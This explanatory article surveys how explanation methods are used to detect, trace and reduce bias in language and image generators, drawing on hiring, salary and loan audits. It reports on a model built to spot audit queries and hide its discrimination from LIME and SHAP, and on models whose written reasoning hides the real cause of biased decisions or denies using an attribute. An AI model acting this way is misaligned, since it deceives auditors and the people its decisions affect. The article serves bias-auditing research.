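# Using explanation methods to find and reduce bias in generative AI models

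## What bias in a generative model is, and what it means to explain it

A generative model is a program that produces new text or images in response to a request, called a prompt. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write text, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion make pictures. Both kinds learn from enormous collections of human writing and photographs, and both can be biased, meaning that they systematically treat or portray groups of people differently in ways the task does not justify. Most research on this bias concerns protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability on which law or ethics restricts discrimination. Explanation methods, also known as explainable AI or XAI, are procedures for finding out what in the prompt, the training data or the model led to an output. Researchers apply them to biased outputs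 partly because they hope that knowing the cause will make the bias easier to remove.

Career advice is a well-documented case. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent four language models 80,000 requests for advice on a job candidate's pay negotiation. The male and female candidates had the same qualifications, experience and occupational context, and differed only in first name and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men, by an average of between $1,594 (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) and $15,915 (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6). When ranking 25 negotiable terms, the models tended to place remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men, although no prompt mentioned children or family. The study also had 500 American adults rate how strongly they associated each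 term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The differences between the models' rankings for men and women tracked those ratings closely (a rank correlation of 0.71, ignoring the sign).

The correlation is good evidence that the models reproduce a familiar stereotype, but it doesn't show where they learned it or which part of the computation produces a lower number for a woman's name.

### How the models produce text and images

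A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It first turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which updates every list. An activation is the list that the model computes at one layer for one position in the text.

Each layer has many attention heads, which move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and brings over a weighted mix of the information there. The rest of the layer then transforms each position separately. This matters for tracing bias because when a résumé opens with the name Emily and the prompt ends by asking whether to interview her, the name can influence the answer only through information that attention heads carry forward.

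After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next one. At temperature zero, it takes the token with the highest score.

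Suppose that "yes" scores 2.0, "no" scores 1.8 and everything else is negligible. At temperature 1, the model answers "yes" 55% of the time. If changing the name on the résumé lowers the score for "yes" to 1.7, that share falls modestly, to about 47%. At temperature 0, the same change switches the answer from always "yes" to always "no". A very small internal difference can therefore flip the answer when the candidate is borderline.

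What each layer does depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. They then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, a stage called post-training. A bias can enter at either stage, and post-training can also weaken or reverse an existing bias.

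Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to pictures, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes part of the estimated noise and repeats, typically for some tens of steps. A separate component, the text encoder, turns the prompt into activations that the network uses at every step to make the picture fit the words. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" specifies neither sex nor skin colour, but the finished picture has to show both. The network supplies these details from patterns in its training images, and the starting noise decides which of the likely pictures appears. A single image of a male doctor therefore doesn't show that the model is biased, but a hundred images made from different starting noise begin to show a tendency.

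### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

Researchers usually divide the harms of bias into two kinds, following a distinction that Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach made in 2017. A harm of allocation occurs when a system unfairly deprives members of a group of an opportunity or resource, such as a job interview or a loan. A harm of representation lies in how a system portrays a group, and so in what people come to believe about it. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of search engines that returned more images of men than of women for the query "doctor". Crawford's list of representational harms, as recounted in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), includes stereotyping, under-representation and denigration (the use of derogatory language).

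Harms of allocation are easier to count than harms of representation because they happen in separate transactions, such as a decision about who gets an interview. Harms of representation build up slowly through many small exposures, as *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) points out, and they are often a root cause of unfair allocation. The negotiation advice shows how one could lead to the other. No model in that experiment set anyone's pay, but a woman advised to ask for flexible hours may end up with less money than a man with the same record who is advised to ask for equity. Born and her co-authors say that it would take studies of behaviour over time to find out whether real users follow such advice. A portrayal can also be harmful without costing anyone money. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) cites work on how stereotypes serve to justify oppression.

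In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a language system does in producing a sentence from the sentence's effect in the world, and reserve the word "harm" for the effect. This distinction is useful when reading the evidence on bias because nearly all of it concerns model behaviour. A researcher can count stereotyped sentences in a day, but measuring their effects on readers takes far longer, and few studies attempt it.

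Researchers have also been careless about which harm they mean. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that their motivations were often vague. It sorted the papers by technique and placed only four under harms of allocation, against dozens under stereotyping. Hiring audits of language models have since shifted the balance somewhat toward allocation.

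### Why generators are harder to assess than classifiers

A classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels, such as "will repay" or "will default". If the true labels are known, an auditor can compare the classifier's error rates across groups. Several steps of this procedure don't work for a generative model.

A generative model's output is open-ended. Before they could compare rankings, Born and her co-authors ran an exploratory study with 6,000 free-form requests, and the replies contained 139,151 terms. They used automatic extraction, clustering and manual checking to reduce these to a usable list. Each step involves judgment about which phrases mean the same thing, and a different grouping could increase or decrease the measured difference.

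Outputs also vary between identical requests, because the model samples tokens at random at any temperature above zero. A single comparison between a man and a woman may therefore show only that variation. Commercial hiring software can have the same problem. *Humanless Resources?*, Privacy International's July 2026 report on tests of two AI recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm had scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. The usual remedy is to repeat each test and measure, as a baseline, how much the output changes when the prompt stays the same.

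There is also often no correct answer, such as a right salary target for a fictitious marketing manager or a right sex for the doctor in a picture. An auditor can only compare groups with each other or with a target mix that someone has chosen, and that choice must itself be justified. The clause "that the task does not justify" in the definition of bias matters here because it distinguishes good advice that responds to a user's stated wish for parental leave from the same advice based on a first name, which is stereotyping. Reasonable people will disagree about cases between these two.

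A model can look fair or unfair depending on which output the auditor examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymised résumés, made a female and a male version of each for six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five language models for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short written rationale. Every model's average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by about 1% to 3%. The job lists leaned only slightly towards managerial posts for men, so an auditor who read only those lists would have reported little bias. The rationales described the female versions with more words for warmth and fewer for drive and competence, though much of that difference followed adjectives that the researchers had written into the résumés.

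### Selection gaps and counterfactual pairs

For decisions with two outcomes, a simple measure of bias is the selection gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives the favourable answer. If a model recommends an interview for 62 of 100 men and 55 of 100 women, the gap is 7 percentage points.

The gap alone does not show that gender caused it, because the men may have had better résumés. Researchers therefore build counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the signal of a protected attribute. The signal is often a proxy, information that reveals the attribute without naming it, such as a first name. Labour economists have long sent employers matched applications of this kind, and the method works almost unchanged on language models and costs much less.

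Pairs also allow a second count, the number whose answer flips when the signal changes. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the man gets an interview and c the number in which only the woman does. With n pairs, the gap is (b − c) ÷ n, and the share that flips is (b + c) ÷ n. Many different patterns of decisions fit the same 62 and 55:

| Both interviewed | Only the man (b) | Only the woman (c) | Neither | Gap | Flipped pairs | McNemar statistic |
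|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 7 | 0 | 38 | 7 points | 7 | 5.1 |
| 42 | 20 | 13 | 25 | 7 points | 33 | 1.1 |
| 17 | 45 | 38 | 0 | 7 points | 83 | 0.4 |

The last column gives (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c), a standard test of whether b and c differ by more than chance would produce. Values above about 3.8 are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When 7 pairs flip and all of them favour the man, the evidence of a tilt towards men is fairly strong. When 83 pairs flip, a surplus of 7 in one direction could easily be chance, but the signal, or something that came with it, has still changed the outcome for most candidates.

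Real audits show the same divergence. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of profiles, with a distinctively White name on one profile and a distinctively Black name on the other. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 points, and its decision flipped in 1,396 pairs. OpenAI's later GPT-oss-120b favoured Black names by 0.16 points, a gap well within chance. But its decision flipped in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total and twice as many as for GPT-3.5-turbo. These flips nearly cancelled out, with 1,382 in one direction and 1,421 in the other.

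Some of the 2,803 flips may have causes other than racial discrimination. Gao and his co-authors did not test swapping one White name for another, and a model that is sensitive to names in general would flip many of those pairs too. Names also carry other information, such as class and education. Still, the flips show that there can be a great deal of arbitrary treatment even when the gap is near zero.

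Averages can also hide opposite gaps in different occupations. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, described an audit published in *PNAS* that found such gaps. The models penalised candidates of whichever gender was the minority in an occupation, and the effects on women and men nearly cancelled in the average. In occupations with fewer than 10% women, a female candidate's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 points lower.

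A pair also cannot show whether the model favours one group or penalises the other. Adding a third version with no signal helps. Elass (2024) preregistered such a design in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, in which the model is told that the job seeker is a woman, that the job seeker is a man, or nothing about gender.

### Detecting, explaining and removing a bias

All of this is detection. Explaining a bias and removing it are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

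The hiring audit of 14 models is a clear example of detecting bias without explaining it. None of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the direction of the bias. The timing is consistent with this, but they compared release dates and outputs and did not test the training itself, so the suggestion remains a hypothesis.

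People also try to remove biases without explaining them, most often by adding an instruction to the prompt. In the *PNAS* audit, according to Carrasco Farré's comments for SMC España, asking the model to be neutral did almost nothing, while asking it to favour women overcorrected the candidates' scores by more than 20%. In his experience, many companies rely on such instructions. An explanation might have shown in advance why the neutral instruction would fail, but it might not have suggested anything better. Knowing which training texts gave a model a stereotype does not by itself provide a way to remove it.

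### Where an explanation can look

An explanation of a biased output can look in four places, and each requires a different kind of access to the model.

| Place | What the investigator does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Changes parts of the prompt and records how the output responds | Prompts only |
| Training data | Searches for the examples that pushed the model towards the output | The data, and for many methods the weights |
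| Stated reasons | Reads the model's justification, or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) | Prompts only, if the provider shows the reasoning |
| Internal computation | Reads activations and alters them to see which ones cause the output | The weights |

Methods for explaining the internal computation range from switching off single attention heads to using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a few recognisable features. Outsiders cannot use these methods when a company keeps its model's weights private. Of the four models that gave the salary advice, only Llama has public weights, and it had the smallest gap. An independent researcher studying why Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended nearly $16,000 more to men can vary the prompt and ask the model for its reasons, but cannot examine its internal computation.

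Asking the model for its reasons is the easiest of the four options, but like the other three, it can produce an explanation that is plausible without being faithful. An explanation is plausible if it sounds convincing to a person, and faithful to the degree that it describes what caused the output. Suppose a model recommends $120,000 and cites the candidate's leadership experience. If deleting that experience leaves the figure unchanged, while changing "Mr" to "Ms" lowers it, the stated reason was plausible but unfaithful.

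A follow-up to the résumé experiment gives a hint of this. Keita and colleagues kept the descriptive wording of 300 résumés the same and changed only the name, honorific and pronouns. When acting as a regular recruiter, three of the four models tested gave higher salary estimates with the male header. The same header rarely made a detectable difference to the warmth or drive of the written rationales. The rationales came from a separate request, so they were not, strictly speaking, explanations of the salaries. Still, a manager checking them for bias would have had little chance of noticing the header's effect on the salary estimates.

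A chart that highlights the influential words in a prompt can be unfaithful too, and so can a label that a researcher gives an internal component because it seems to respond to women's names. Researchers can test either explanation by changing what it identifies as the cause, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

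## Tracing a biased output to the prompt and to the training data

The prompt is the easiest place to look for the cause of a biased output. Suppose a language model reads a résumé on which both the name and the college suggest the candidate's race, and gives "interview" a probability of 0.58. An investigator who can read that probability can alter the résumé, run the model again and see how the probability changes. Attribution methods turn such changes into a score for each part of the input. Other methods score training examples to try to find where the model learned the bias.

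### Scoring the parts of a prompt

The simplest method is to leave out one part of the prompt at a time. Suppose the probability of "interview" is 0.50 with neither name nor college, 0.56 with only the name, 0.54 with only the college and 0.58 with both. Leaving out the name lowers the probability from 0.58 to 0.54, so the name scores 0.04. The college scores 0.02. These scores add up to 0.06, although the two together raised the probability by 0.08. The total falls short because the signals overlap, so the college adds 0.04 on its own but only 0.02 when the name is already there. If either one alone were enough to raise the probability to 0.58, both would score zero.

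Shapley values handle this overlap by averaging. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, which here are the parts of the prompt. The investigator starts with none of the parts, adds them one at a time and records how much each addition changes the output. A part's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders of adding the parts.

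| Order | The name adds | The college adds |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06 | 0.58 − 0.56 = 0.02 |
| College first | 0.58 − 0.54 = 0.04 | 0.54 − 0.50 = 0.04 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The values now add up to the full 0.08. For a prompt with n parts, the value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of parts that excludes i, |S| is the number of parts in the set, and v is the model's output when it sees only those parts. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Twenty words already require over a million different prompts, so in practice software tries a sample of them. SHAP is a widely used family of such approximations. A related method, LIME, removes random sets of words and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the weights serving as scores.

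All these scores depend on how the investigator defines "no name". Deleting the name, writing "Candidate A" and averaging over hundreds of names may each give a different starting probability, and so a different score.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, need access to the weights but far fewer runs. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. At the actual input it can be misleading, because an effect may have levelled off. Imagine an output that rises twice as fast as some signal until the signal reaches half strength, and then stays at 1. At full strength the gradient is zero, even though the signal produced the whole output. The method therefore averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

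IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 2 for half the line and 0 for the other half, which averages to the correct answer of 1. In a language model, a token's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers that represent it. One weakness is that most points on the line don't correspond to any real word.

A variant called integrated gap gradients attributes the difference between the outputs for two groups, which is closer to what a study of bias needs. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) points out that the method covers only pairs of groups chosen in advance. For example, an investigator who compares drivers with doctors and waiters with lawyers does not learn what causes the difference between the outputs for drivers and waiters.

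### When the output is a whole text

Each of these methods explains a single number. A classifier outputs such a number, but a generative model might output a page of negotiation advice, so the investigator has to choose a number to represent the text.

One choice is the probability of the exact text that the model wrote:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t of the answer. The logarithm turns the answer's probability into a sum over tokens, so an investigator can score each prompt word's effect on each output word and add up the scores. In a long answer, most of that sum comes from ordinary phrasing, and the few words that carry the bias may add little to it. Once the model has written "she", much of what follows may also depend on that pronoun, so a method that holds the answer fixed will understate the prompt's effect on the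 later words.

A narrower choice is to compare two possible words at one position, such as "he" and "she". This gives a clear result but ignores the rest of the text.

The investigator can also measure a property of many sampled answers, such as the average recommended salary. This measure is closest to what matters in practice, but it is noisy. In the interview example, 100 sampled answers per prompt would give a standard error of about 7 percentage points for the difference between two prompts, which is larger than any effect in the table. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 5,000 answers per prompt.

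*StereoTales* (2026) analyzes whole stories in ten languages. Each prompt sets one attribute of a character. Three language models then extract 19 attributes from the finished story, and a statistical test shows which of the other attributes depend on the one set in the prompt. *StereoTales* runs this analysis on all the languages together and then on each separately, to distinguish associations that a model repeats in every language from those specific to one.

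### Words that push a model towards a stereotype

Studies of individual words can avoid the problem of open-ended output by giving the model two ready-made sentences. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models*, used 204 pairs of Filipino sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. In one pair, Mr Reyes always reprimands either his female helper or his male helper. The method hides each shared word in turn and has the model predict it in both sentences. The word's score is

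b(u) = √JSD(P_more, G) − √JSD(P_less, G)

P_more and P_less are the model's predictions in the more and less stereotyped sentences, G gives the correct word a probability of 1, and √JSD measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. A negative score means the word was easier to predict in the more stereotyped sentence, so it pushes the model towards preferring that sentence. Filipino words often contain several units of meaning, which the software splits into separate tokens, so Gamboa and colleagues averaged the scores of each word's tokens.

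For a model trained only on Filipino, "reprimands" scored −0.0065 and "helper" −0.0032, which would fit a stereotype of women in subordinate jobs. Across the four models, words for people, objects and relationships often pushed the models towards the stereotype. Gamboa and Lee's earlier work on English instead identified words about crime, intimacy and helping.

The contrast between the languages is suggestive at best, because the researchers machine-translated the Filipino words into English before sorting them into categories, and some categories are tiny (GPT-2's percentages for relationship words are consistent with six words out of eleven). Individual scores are also hard to interpret. In the sentence about Mr Reyes, the grammatical marker "ang" scored +0.0078, further from zero than any of the meaningful words. In a pair about promiscuity, the researchers name "fornicating" (−0.0315)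 as the strongest push towards a stereotype of gay men, but the word for "and" scores −0.040 in their table.

Agreement between explanation methods is only slightly reassuring. *CALM* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a dataset of stereotypes and found a high overlap in the words they rated as influential, including "terrorist" and "criminals". But both methods work by altering the text, so they may make the same errors.

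### Comparing hundreds of continuations

*Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents TreeTracer, a visual tool that shows many possible continuations of a prompt at once. The user writes a prompt with a gap, such as "[name] decided to work as", and chooses two lists of words to fill it, such as female and male names. In the case studies, the software took 15 words from each list and sampled 15 continuations for each word, giving 225 per list. It kept the six most common sentence structures, merged matching words and drew the result as a tree with thicker branches for more probable words.

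A word can be missing from all these samples and still have a substantial probability. TreeTracer therefore takes every word in the combined tree and computes its average probability after each of the two lists, A and B:

split = p(word | A) ÷ [ p(word | A) + p(word | B) ]

If "she" has an average probability of 0.70 after "nurse" and "receptionist" and 0.10 after "doctor" and "mechanic", the split is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10) = 0.875. An even split is 0.5.

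Pelossi and colleagues gave Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, a sentence about what a new graduate wants to become. The word "lawyer" split nearly evenly, at 48.7% towards female names. The figure was 40.7% for "doctor", 60.2% for "teacher" and 31.4% for "professional", which led to continuations such as "soccer player". In the much older GPT-2 XL, the word "religious" leaned 80.5% towards Arab nationalities over Western ones. The larger Apertus 70B described an ideal chief executive as a "visionary leader" when told the executive was a man, and as someone who "leads with empathy, understanding and kindness" when told she was a woman.

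The split does not show how common a word is. Probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001 give a split of 67%, even though the model would almost never produce the word. The case studies also include no margins of error, and with only 15 names per group, a few unusual ones could shift the result. Seven computer science students tried the tool and gave it a good usability score, but the study did not measure whether the tool made their judgments of bias more accurate.

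### Fooling an attribution method

The main objection to attribution scores is that a model's owner can manipulate them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with classifiers. LIME and SHAP query a model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these artificial cases and attached it to a discriminatory classifier. The combined system decided by race when a case looked real and by a harmless feature when it looked artificial. Because the explanations relied heavily on artificial cases, they pointed to the harmless feature. A company could use the same trick to pass off a discriminatory model as fair, which critics call fairwashing.

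Later work offered two defences. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2022) generated more realistic altered inputs, which are harder for a detector to spot. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) used anomaly detection to catch models that behave differently on altered inputs.

Realistic inputs also have a drawback. If the software replaces a missing college with one that typically goes with the candidate's name, it attributes the college's effect to the name, even if the model ignores names.

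The same attack could in principle work on a language model, since a prompt with words deleted often looks broken. Swapping one ordinary name for another leaves a normal résumé, so results from counterfactual pairs are harder to manipulate than scores based on deletions. An auditor who suspects manipulation can use these pairs as a check.

### From an output to training examples

Finding the word that triggers a bias doesn't reveal where the model learned to react to it. Ideally, an investigator would remove one training document, retrain the model and see whether the output changed, but repeating this for every document is impossible at the scale of a large language model. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

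I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the output under investigation. L is the loss, which is lower for text to which the model assigns higher probability, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves around the final weights. A high score means that, after correcting for this curvature, the changes to the weights that make z more probable also make z′ more probable. Computing H exactly takes far too much computation for a large model, so practical methods approximate it or omit it.

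Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations in cases where they knew the right answer. They trained small models with and without all sentences of a certain kind, to confirm that the model learned something from those sentences. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training examples were of that kind. The best result was 86%, for sentences like "There are few cars". For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", it was 30%, while a keyword search found them every time. For facts, it was 35% at most. Many of the wrong examples were still related to the query, such as a sentence that mentioned Paris but not France.

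Stereotypes may be even harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that plausibly depend on specific examples, whereas a stereotype about nurses could come from millions of scattered sentences. They warn that mistakes could lead people to blame or remove the wrong data. Estimates also vary with the randomness of training, a problem *f-INE* (2025) addresses. *f-INE* planted 50 slanted instructions about a public figure, such as Joe Biden, in clean training data, so the examples to look for were known in advance. Planting stereotypes in the same way would be a fairer test of whether these methods work for social bias.

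### From the training data to the finished model

Counting words is cruder than computing influence, but it works on an entire body of text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo 7B, a language model with public training data. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Most of the gendered words were female for only 28 occupations. They then generated more than three million texts from three versions of the model and measured how far occupations were, on average, from an even split between men and women. A distance of 0.25 corresponds to a split of 75 to 25.

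| | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|
| Training data | 0.25 |
| Base model | 0.35 |
| After training on example answers | 0.21 |
| After further training on preferred answers | 0.25 |

The base model exaggerated the gender imbalance in its data. The last version's imbalance matched the data's in size but not in direction, because it over-represented women in most occupations. Thaler and colleagues suggest that more balanced post-training data caused the change, since the example answers were 61% male and 39% female. That may be part of the explanation, but data that still lean male don't obviously make a model lean female. The base model also received different prompts, because it could only complete unfinished sentences.

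*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) reports the same puzzle in the newer OLMo 3. Four successive versions of the model wrote stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model after the first stage of post-training and 3.14 times after the last. If the base model had chosen women half the time, the final version would do so 76% of the time. Word counts cannot account for a shift of this size, because the data for the first stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and mentions of most of the occupations studied were more often male than female.

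*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined when bias appears, using more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, as the model developed basic language ability. It then stayed fairly stable, including through post-training. The model tended to favour a stereotype more strongly when the words in that stereotype appeared together more often in the training data.

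This result seems to conflict with the large shifts towards women because the studies measured different things. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of paired sentences, while Thaler's and Gadhia's teams looked at who appears in longer generated texts. A model can write about more women in every job and still make nurses female more often than mechanics. Both teams found that occupational stereotypes persisted in this way.

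### Repairing the prompt and the data

If attribution points to the candidate's name, deleting the name may leave part of a racial gap in place, because language models can also infer race from college names. In the interview example, deleting the name lowers the probability from 0.58 to 0.54. This drop of 0.04 is smaller than the name's Shapley value of 0.05 because the college still carries some of the same signal. Deleting the college as well would remove both signals, but also relevant information about the candidate's education. For image generators, another method leaves the model unchanged and automatically searches for prompt wording that produces a more balanced set of pictures.

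Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training data. For each sentence with gendered words, software adds a copy with the gender swapped, such as "the doctor finished her shift" for "the doctor finished his shift". A collection with 80 sentences about male doctors and 20 about female doctors ends up with 100 of each. Zhao and colleagues (2018) combined this with corrected word representations in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The combination removed the gender bias in their test without significantly reducing accuracy on standard benchmarks. But the task was narrow, and English marks gender with a fairly short list of words. There is no comparable list for race, and some gender swaps produce false statements, such as men giving birth.

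Removing or remixing whole sources of training data has had inconsistent effects on bias. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 different data mixtures. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. Each removal of a source raised the religion score on one test and the physical appearance score on the other. Keeping only documents that a quality filter rated highly raised the overall bias score by 3.7 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

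Some of these differences may be due to chance. In a separate set of models, changing only the random seed moved the physical appearance score by as much as 19 points, and the comparison of data mixtures used only one seed per mixture. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. Their evidence on when bias appears supports this, but they did not find a dependable way to do it in their experiments with data.

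*Reveal-to-Revise* (Mohammad and Meherab, 2025) uses attribution during the training of a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images while a critic learns to distinguish them from real ones. Grad-CAM++ produces a heat map of the image regions that most affect a classification. During training, the software makes heat maps for a small share of the generated images and adjusts the weights when the highlighted regions match known signs of bias. A separate penalty discourages differences in group statistics between the generated and real images. If 80% of the doctors in the training pictures are men, this penalty is lowest when 80% of the generated doctors are men too. The penalty can therefore keep the model from exaggerating an imbalance in the training data, but it can't correct the imbalance itself.

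The image tests used MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. The full system classified 93.2% of examples correctly on a version of MNIST with text descriptions added. In a separate comparison, removing the bias feedback lowered accuracy by 3 points. These results suggest that attribution feedback is compatible with good accuracy on simple images, but they cannot show that the method makes portrayals of people fairer, because the pictures contain no people. Mohammad and Meherab define a measure of the gap between protected groups but report no values for it.

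## Explanations in words: what models say about their own bias

Attribution methods produce scores that an investigator must interpret. A language model can also explain a decision in words, either in its chain of thought before answering or afterwards, when asked. These explanations often leave out attributes that affect yes-or-no decisions about people. If they were faithful, anyone could check a model for bias by reading them. Written reasoning is more informative on harder problems, however, and some researchers have used models' explanations to make later output more balanced.

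### Reading the reasoning when a decision flips

In the usual test, the model reasons about both versions in a counterfactual pair and decides. The cue that differs may be a protected attribute or anything else that should not matter. Pairs with the same decision give little evidence about the cue. In the pairs that flip, the investigator checks whether the reasoning gives the cue as a reason:

mention rate = flipped pairs whose reasoning cites the cue ÷ all flipped pairs

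If clearly more flips go in one direction than the other and the mention rate is low, the cue affects decisions in a way that someone reading the reasoning would usually miss.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they showed the models example questions whose correct answer was always option A, followed by a new question with a different correct answer. The models often switched to A and defended it in their reasoning without mentioning the pattern. On questions about people from different social groups, the models justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

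In a test like this, the investigator has to suspect a cue before checking it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for cues. A language model read 30 applications from a dataset, without seeing any decisions, and proposed attributes that might sway a decision. Software then wrote two versions of each application, one that played the attribute up and one that removed it, and a judge model discarded attributes whose versions also differed in other ways. The model under investigation reasoned about each version and made a decision. An attribute counted as an unstated bias if the decisions that changed between versions leaned significantly in one direction under McNemar's test, and the reasoning cited the attribute in at most 30% of those pairs. The threshold for significance became stricter as the number of attributes grew.

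In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two loan applications with identical finances that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejected application, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approved one. It didn't cite religion as a reason in either case. The model answered each version only once, so a single flip like this could be random. But across 2,500 applications, Claude approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the flipped pairs.

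Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on three tasks. The effects below are differences in acceptance rates, in percentage points.

| Task | Models with an unstated gender bias | Largest gender effect | Models with an unstated racial or ethnic bias | Largest racial or ethnic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Loan approval | 5 | 2.8 | 2 | 6.0 |
| University admissions | 3 | 6.0 | 4 | 5.8 |

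All of these gender effects favoured women, and all of the racial and ethnic effects favoured minority groups. Gao and colleagues also found racial effects favouring minority groups in most of the newer models in their hiring audit.

The search also found attributes that a hand-built audit of race and sex would miss. Two models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone, and three did so when the applicant's English was proficient. QwQ-32B, a Chinese reasoning model, recommended interviews 4 percentage points more often for candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description mentioned no languages. The method can't determine which of these differences are unjustified. Proficient English could be a proxy for national origin, while a lender might defend a preference for formality by arguing that it shows care.

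As a check, the researchers instructed a model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The search found 34 of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. The findings on unmodified models are less certain. A third of the effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The hiring task also covered only software engineering, so the bias in favour of women may not hold for other jobs.

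xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast seemed the most candid of the seven. Its reasoning mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of responses, against 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, however, it typically noted the applicant's background and dismissed it as irrelevant. The study counts such a dismissal as a mention, so a model could deny using an attribute, use it anyway and still escape the label "unstated". For a loan officer reading the file, a false denial would arguably be worse than silence.

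### Why the reasoning can leave out the cause

A model processes the whole application before it writes the first word of its reasoning. By then its activations may already make one answer more likely, and the reasoning may only justify that answer. This could explain the two loan decisions. Alternatively, the sentence about religion may have changed how much weight the model gave the debt in its reasoning. The reasoning would then have helped produce the decision, but without mentioning that sentence's influence. Correcting the reasoning would change the decision only in the second case.

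Training does not necessarily make models' reports more accurate either. Developers can reward a correct answer or a convincing explanation, but they rarely know the true cause of an output, so they have little to check an explanation against. Training may also discourage models from mentioning race or sex, since human raters would presumably mark down a recommendation that openly cited either. Grok's unusual habits suggest that developers' choices make a difference, but the comparison of seven models did not test whether training has this effect.

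Training a model to reason at length doesn't appear to solve the problem of unstated biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without its reasoning training, on loan approval. Both models had the same number of unstated biases, although the biases differed.

### When written reasoning carries information

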